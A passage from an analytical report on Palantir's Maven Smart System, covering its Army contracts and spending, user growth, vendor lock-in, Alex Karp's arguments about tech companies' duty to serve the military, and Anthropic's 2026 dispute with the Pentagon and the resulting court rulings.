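The table lists MSS purchases that Army contracting offices have handled since 2023. Most of the values are contract ceilings, the most the government may spend.

| Date | Purchase | Value |
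|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Palantir licences and on-site support staff | The Army redacted the amount |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract for MSS | Up to $480 million |
| September 2024 | Five-year Army Research Laboratory contract for MSS licences | Up to $99.8 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling on the May 2024 contract | Up to $1.275 billion, replacing the $480 million |

The May 2024 contract took MSS from prototype to production, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Its first order, for $153 million, paid for more licences. Palantir's executives said at the time that the work would at first cover five combatant commands, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The September 2024 contract had a ceiling of $99.8 million. The government had committed $20 million of that when Federal Compass' *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO) for Research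 and Development* recorded the contract. According to GovConWire, the contract was meant to make MSS easier to access and to improve coordination between strategic and tactical operations.

The government has committed about $329 million to Palantir under the main Maven contract, according to the contracts database HigherGov. That is roughly a quarter of the contract's $1.3 billion ceiling, so headlines that cite the ceiling overstate what Palantir has received.

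That share could rise quickly. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August. That one-year request exceeds the ceiling on Palantir's main contract through 2029, although some of the money would go to development and integration. CSIS gives a combined figure of $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

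### Who uses it

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference in September 2026 that about 50,000 people used it in January and that the number had passed 100,000 since the Iran war began. NATO allies also use it.

Mazol linked the latest growth to the war, but the numbers do not show that the war sped it up. The user base grew by a factor of 2.5 in the eight months from May 2025 to January 2026, which matches Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. It roughly doubled in the next eight months, most of them after the war began. The war may have kept growth from slowing further.

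The number of accounts will probably keep rising whatever happens in combat. The Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts from 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Some of these people will seldom open the program, and others will use it for work that has little to do with targets. Stanley, who heads the office in charge of MSS, said in September that the Pentagon was finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He added that the Iran war had shown the need for a better view of the department's munitions stocks.

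### Dependence on one supplier

By 2023, the government had certified that only Palantir could do this job. In the U.S. Army's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), officials invoked a rule that allows a purchase without full competition when there is "only one responsible source". Poulson, writing that year, quotes their explanation that competing systems had "insufficient connectivity" and would have needed dozens or even hundreds of additional data integrations.

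The certification that no other company could do the work was probably accurate, but it also shows how a buyer becomes locked in. Palantir had spent about five years connecting its software to military data at the government's expense, and those connections then became the reason for ruling out rivals. Because each new data source adds to those connections, it also makes the next certification easier to justify.

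The Army solicited one bid for the May 2024 contract and received one. Federal Compass lists 999 offers for the smaller contract that September, but that number is almost certainly a placeholder, so it is unclear whether any other company bid.

The Pentagon has some protection against dependence on Palantir. A Marine Corps message describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform built on commercial software, in which the Defense Department owns the data and the interfaces. Other companies' AI can feed detections into it. The department could therefore take its data to another supplier, and it can change the models inside MSS without replacing the whole system. But a new supplier would have to rebuild the connections, and the military would have to retrain a hundred thousand people, perhaps during a war.

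A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the outcome depends on whether Palantir tries to make MSS "the platform of platforms" for command and control, which "would lock them in for a decade". The official distinguished between software that shows commanders a situation and software they use to direct attacks, and said that MSS "could, in theory" become the second kind once it was a program of record. MSS already worked that way in the Pentagon's demonstrations that March. Burger was concerned about personal ties between technology executives and the Trump administration. She pointed out that Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, is close to the vice-president, but offered no evidence that this had affected the decision on Maven.

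Feinberg's case for the change is that commanders need a system with stable funding and planned development. Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not organise training, maintenance and staff for a tool until it becomes a program of record, and that MSS had therefore lacked formal training and enough computing power. She still doubted that the designation was strictly necessary. She said MSS had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and she feared that the new status might stifle it.

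Her argument about training and computing power is convincing, because an officer who does not know when the software tends to fail is more likely to accept a bad detection. But that argument supports steady funding whoever supplies the software. Feinberg's memo attached the budget line to a product that Palantir builds. The Pentagon could instead have set up the line for a common military map and required suppliers to compete for it at intervals.

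Michael has drawn the opposite lesson about language models. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that this would never happen again with any one model. He was referring to the models inside MSS, which are easier to replace than MSS itself.

The department also relies on Palantir outside Maven. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the company, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A year later Feinberg told officials in a draft memo to find up to $244 million for Palantir's services through March 2027, according to *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026). He mentioned delays in producing munitions but did not specify which programmes the money would support.

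### Outside scrutiny

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven again since the 2022 review of its contracts. The resulting report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified, and the public knows little about it beyond its title. Its number, DODIG-2026-055, places it in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The inspectors made one recommendation, which they do not mark as significant and which the public listing shows as still open.

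The inspectors therefore found at least one thing they wanted changed, but it could be anything from a missing document to a weakness in how NGA tests its models. The title suggests that they looked at NGA's handling of Maven rather than Palantir's contracts, so even a fully favourable report would not address the concerns about dependence. If the recommendation concerned MSS, Feinberg's transfer may also have made it harder to carry out, because the office that now manages the system is not the one the inspectors evaluated.

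The inspectors' 2022 warning about losing experienced people still applies. In November 2026 an anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer the MSS program director and that several other senior posts in the renamed office were empty. By then the office had removed every official except Stanley and his deputy from its website's leadership page. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the program.

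## Karp's contrast with companies that refused defence work

Alex Karp, Palantir's co-founder and chief executive, has argued since 2018 that American technology companies have a duty to work with their country's military. His main example of a company failing in that duty was Google, because it left Project Maven. The argument is weak against a company that leaves, since the government can hire another, but stronger against one that stays and keeps a say over how the military uses its product. Pentagon officials came to see the AI company Anthropic as the second kind in 2026.

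### What Karp has said

Pulse Uganda's *Silicon Valley doesn't like Trump; it can still work with the government* reproduces Karp's 2018 interview with The New York Times. Karp said he did not know how anyone could tell a Marine about software that might help him come home and then refuse to let him use it. He had voted for Hillary Clinton and would have preferred a different president, but he thought companies should support the military whoever held the office. He warned that refusing would make people outside Silicon Valley "legitimately pretty upset".

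In September 2019 Karp criticised Google in The Washington Post. "The U.S. Marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk. This is wrong," he wrote, in a passage quoted by TriplePundit, a website about corporate responsibility. Palantir was already working on Maven, and when that news leaked in December, Karp would not confirm it. "If this were true, I'd be very proud," he told CNBC (Feuer, 2020, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company’s relationship with government agencies*). Input reported that in the same interview he called military AI "a zero-sum thing" and said the country with the most powerful AI would set the rules.

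In a letter accompanying Palantir's August 2020 filing to list its shares, Karp said the company shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values" (Los Angeles Times, *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance*, 2020). He complained that defence work had become controversial while businesses built on advertising had not.

He developed these ideas in *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Quillette (2025) describes it as an extension of an earlier attack by Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman. Fox Business' *Palantir CEO rips Silicon Valley's values* reports that in 2019 Thiel accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military rather than the American one, which Google denied. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. The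 post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. In the summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska again use the example of a Marine, writing that if one asks for a better rifle, "we should build it", and "the same goes for ...".

Karp makes four logically independent claims in these texts: that elected officials, not engineers, should decide military policy; that companies owe a debt to the state that protects them; that America's adversaries will not pause; and that consumer technology is a poor use of talent.

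### Who decides military policy

Karp wrote in 2019 that such decisions belonged to elected representatives and judges, not "unelected engineers running global businesses". He added in 2020 that engineers know more than most people about software but not about "what justice requires", Quartz reported.

This does not describe what happened at Google. Its employees' petition said, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." That was a demand about their own employer, and it left the Pentagon free to continue Maven, which it did with other suppliers. Even a defender of the Pentagon's later action against Anthropic accepts this distinction. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

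Karp would have a better case if every capable company refused, because a few executives could then block a policy that voters had chosen. This may have looked possible in 2018, since workers at Microsoft and Amazon were also protesting against government contracts, but both companies went on to work on Maven.

Employees also have consciences. *Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Karp's answer to staff who object to Palantir's work is "Don't work here". That answer allows an engineer to refuse the work by resigning, as about a dozen people at Google did, but it is hard to see why the engineer may not also try to persuade the employer to refuse it. The comparison with Marines does not settle the question either because, as TriplePundit points out, military law requires service members to disobey plainly illegal orders, and companies are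 not under military command.

In 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published an open letter criticising the company's work with the Trump administration. They are harder for Karp to dismiss than Google's protesters, because they had chosen to work for a company known for serving the military and intelligence agencies. In 2018 Karp said that America's checks and balances meant "no one person has the ability to do insane things". Someone who has lost confidence in those checks can accept defence work in general and still object to what Palantir does for a particular president.

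Karp has since made a large exception to his own rule. He favours limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and he wants the industry to write them. "Quite frankly, I think we should self-impose them," he told Mathews in March 2026 (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, 2026). But elected officials oversee domestic agencies too. He treats the Pentagon differently because it faces people who are "trying to kill our service members", a reason based on danger rather than on who has the democratic right to decide.

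### What companies owe the state

In 2020 Karp wrote that the corporate form is "a product of the state and would not exist without it". By 2026 he and Zamiska were saying that Silicon Valley owed a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers were obliged to take part in national defence. History partly supports them. Hewlett-Packard built sonar and radar equipment for the government in the Second World War, and a Pentagon research agency funded the early internet.

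But a company can meet an obligation to the state without building weapons software. Companies pay taxes, and Google still offered to work with the military on cybersecurity and health care after leaving Maven. If the obligation comes from being a corporation, a supermarket has it as much as Google does. If it comes from government support, Google probably owes less than Palantir, which started with the help of $2 million from the CIA's venture-capital arm. Karp himself said in 2018 that government ties had played no relevant part when the consumer internet began.

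Karp does ask the same of other people. The 2026 summary calls national service a universal duty and suggests moving away from an all-volunteer military, so that everyone shares the risk of the next war.

### Adversaries that will not pause

Fortune (2023) reported that Karp, in a New York Times article that year, granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" but argued that an arms race was already under way. The 2026 summary likewise states that someone will build AI weapons and that the only question is who will do so.

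Karp does not oppose limits in principle. He told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such weapons. He calls it a fact that they will. He may be right, but that would show only that the United States needs some capable suppliers, not that every company must be one or that the military needs AI for every purpose. A rival's progress also does not make an unreliable weapon reliable, and unreliability was one of Anthropic's objections in 2026.

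### Consumer products and talent

*Top Palantir execs slam Silicon Valley* (Ma, 2025) reports that Karp and Zamiska, in an essay adapted from the book, complained that Silicon Valley had turned to "trivial yet solvable inconveniences" such as online shopping and food delivery. "Free email is not enough," they wrote in the summary, probably referring to Google.

Maven is a poor example for Karp's argument, although many people will agree with him about food delivery. The military has gained a good deal from work that he considers a distraction. Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, wanted Google because its AI laboratories were among the best in the world, and consumer products had paid for them. Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir later put into MSS, began as a general commercial product.

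### Palantir's own interest

"I obviously am very biased," Karp said in 2018. Palantir profits when the government buys software, and it won its place in Maven because Google left. Palantir warned investors in a 2020 filing that "being perceived as yielding to activism" could damage its relations with government customers, so supporting the Pentagon was good business as well as a conviction. Karp has sold about $3 billion of stock since the company went public, but he told Semafor that he is not "primarily money driven".

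Karp's motives are probably mixed, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. Palantir was losing about $580 million a year when he wrote the 2020 letter, so its loyalty had not yet made it profitable. If other software companies took his advice, Palantir would also face more competition for defence contracts. But MSS depends on AI models that other companies make, so Palantir needs those companies to be willing to serve the military.

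Karp has also been more open about what the work involves than Google was about Maven. In a 2022 letter published by Palantir, he wrote that lives had "been saved and taken" as a result of the company's software.

A more damaging objection, which Posner makes in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*, is that Palantir picks its customers too. Some of its choices fit Karp's principles. Palantir said in its 2020 filing that it rejects work with America's adversaries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020). But Palantir has also turned down lawful work for its own government. Levine, New York City's comptroller, writes in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* that the company said in 2020 it had purposely declined work for the deportation arm of Immigration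 and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It reportedly took on such work later, and in 2025 ICE gave it a $30 million contract for a platform that tracks deportations. While it refused this work, Palantir was using the same freedom that Google had used with Maven.

### Google's return

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified military work. Karp can therefore no longer cite Google as a company that refuses defence work.

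This does not show that he persuaded anyone. Google had never ruled out all military work, and its competitors were now doing it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts with the Pentagon by March 2026. Staying out by then would have meant giving up a large market to a company's closest rivals, rather than the small contract at stake in 2018.

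### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic began offering Claude to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024. The company obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in writing, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off.

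In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

Palantir may have helped start the quarrel. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, alleged that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, and that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

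On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

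Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Claude was still in MSS when the Iran war began the next day.

Karp commented twice in the following two weeks. At a conference he warned that if AI companies took away white-collar jobs and also "screw the military", the government would nationalise their technology. This was a harsher version of his 2018 warning about public anger. He then told Mathews that he supported "wide license" for the Pentagon and that there was "never a sense that these products would be used domestically". He said he was "very sympathetic" to arguments against using them inside the United States. On surveillance,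 Karp and Anthropic wanted much the same outcome. If the Pentagon had no such plans, Anthropic's limit would have barely restricted it, and the real dispute was whether a supplier could write such a limit into a contract.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic filed two cases, one before Lin in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington.

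| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Washington | The judges refused to suspend the label under the second law |
| 27 August | California | Lin ruled that the label under the first law and the wider ban were illegal |
| 25 September | Washington | The judges upheld Claude's exclusion under the second law, 2–1 |

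In an earlier order in March, Lin noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood despite her injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

Lin found in her August ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The only official rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here". Lin found that these actions did not fit a real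 fear of sabotage, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court deferred much more to the military. In April its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September two of the three judges found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. The September decision did not itself overturn Lin's, because the cases concerned different laws. It mattered for MSS because it allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

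### The effect on MSS

Gioino had predicted in March that losing Claude would force Palantir into a costly rebuild of its platform. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some models with downloadable weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If MSS uses the same models, Google's AI now runs inside the software that Palantir built after Google left Project Maven.

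Sankar's claim is plausible, because Palantir designed its platform to let users switch models. It is also convenient for the company, because if models are interchangeable, Palantir's own software is the part the Pentagon cannot easily replace. Karp had already told investors that the business was not about "being beholden to one model" (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*). Without a public comparison of MSS before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell whether its users lost anything.

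### How Anthropic's case differs from Google's

Google and Anthropic each refused something the Pentagon wanted, and each time the military found other suppliers while Palantir kept or gained a central place. Google's executives gave way to pressure from employees, whereas Anthropic's chief executive led the refusal himself. Google gave up Maven altogether, but Anthropic had accepted that its model would help the military fight and wanted to stay. Google let its contract run out without being punished, while the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor.

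Karp's claim about elected officials fits Anthropic better than it fitted Google. A company that stays but sets conditions restricts what the military can do for as long as its product is in use, whereas a company that leaves places no limits on what the military does next. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a military has good reason to want another supplier, because a commander in a fight should not have to wait for a company's permission.

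Yet the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without the label, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it remove Claude. Karp's principle supports changing suppliers, but not ordering contractors to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth did in February.
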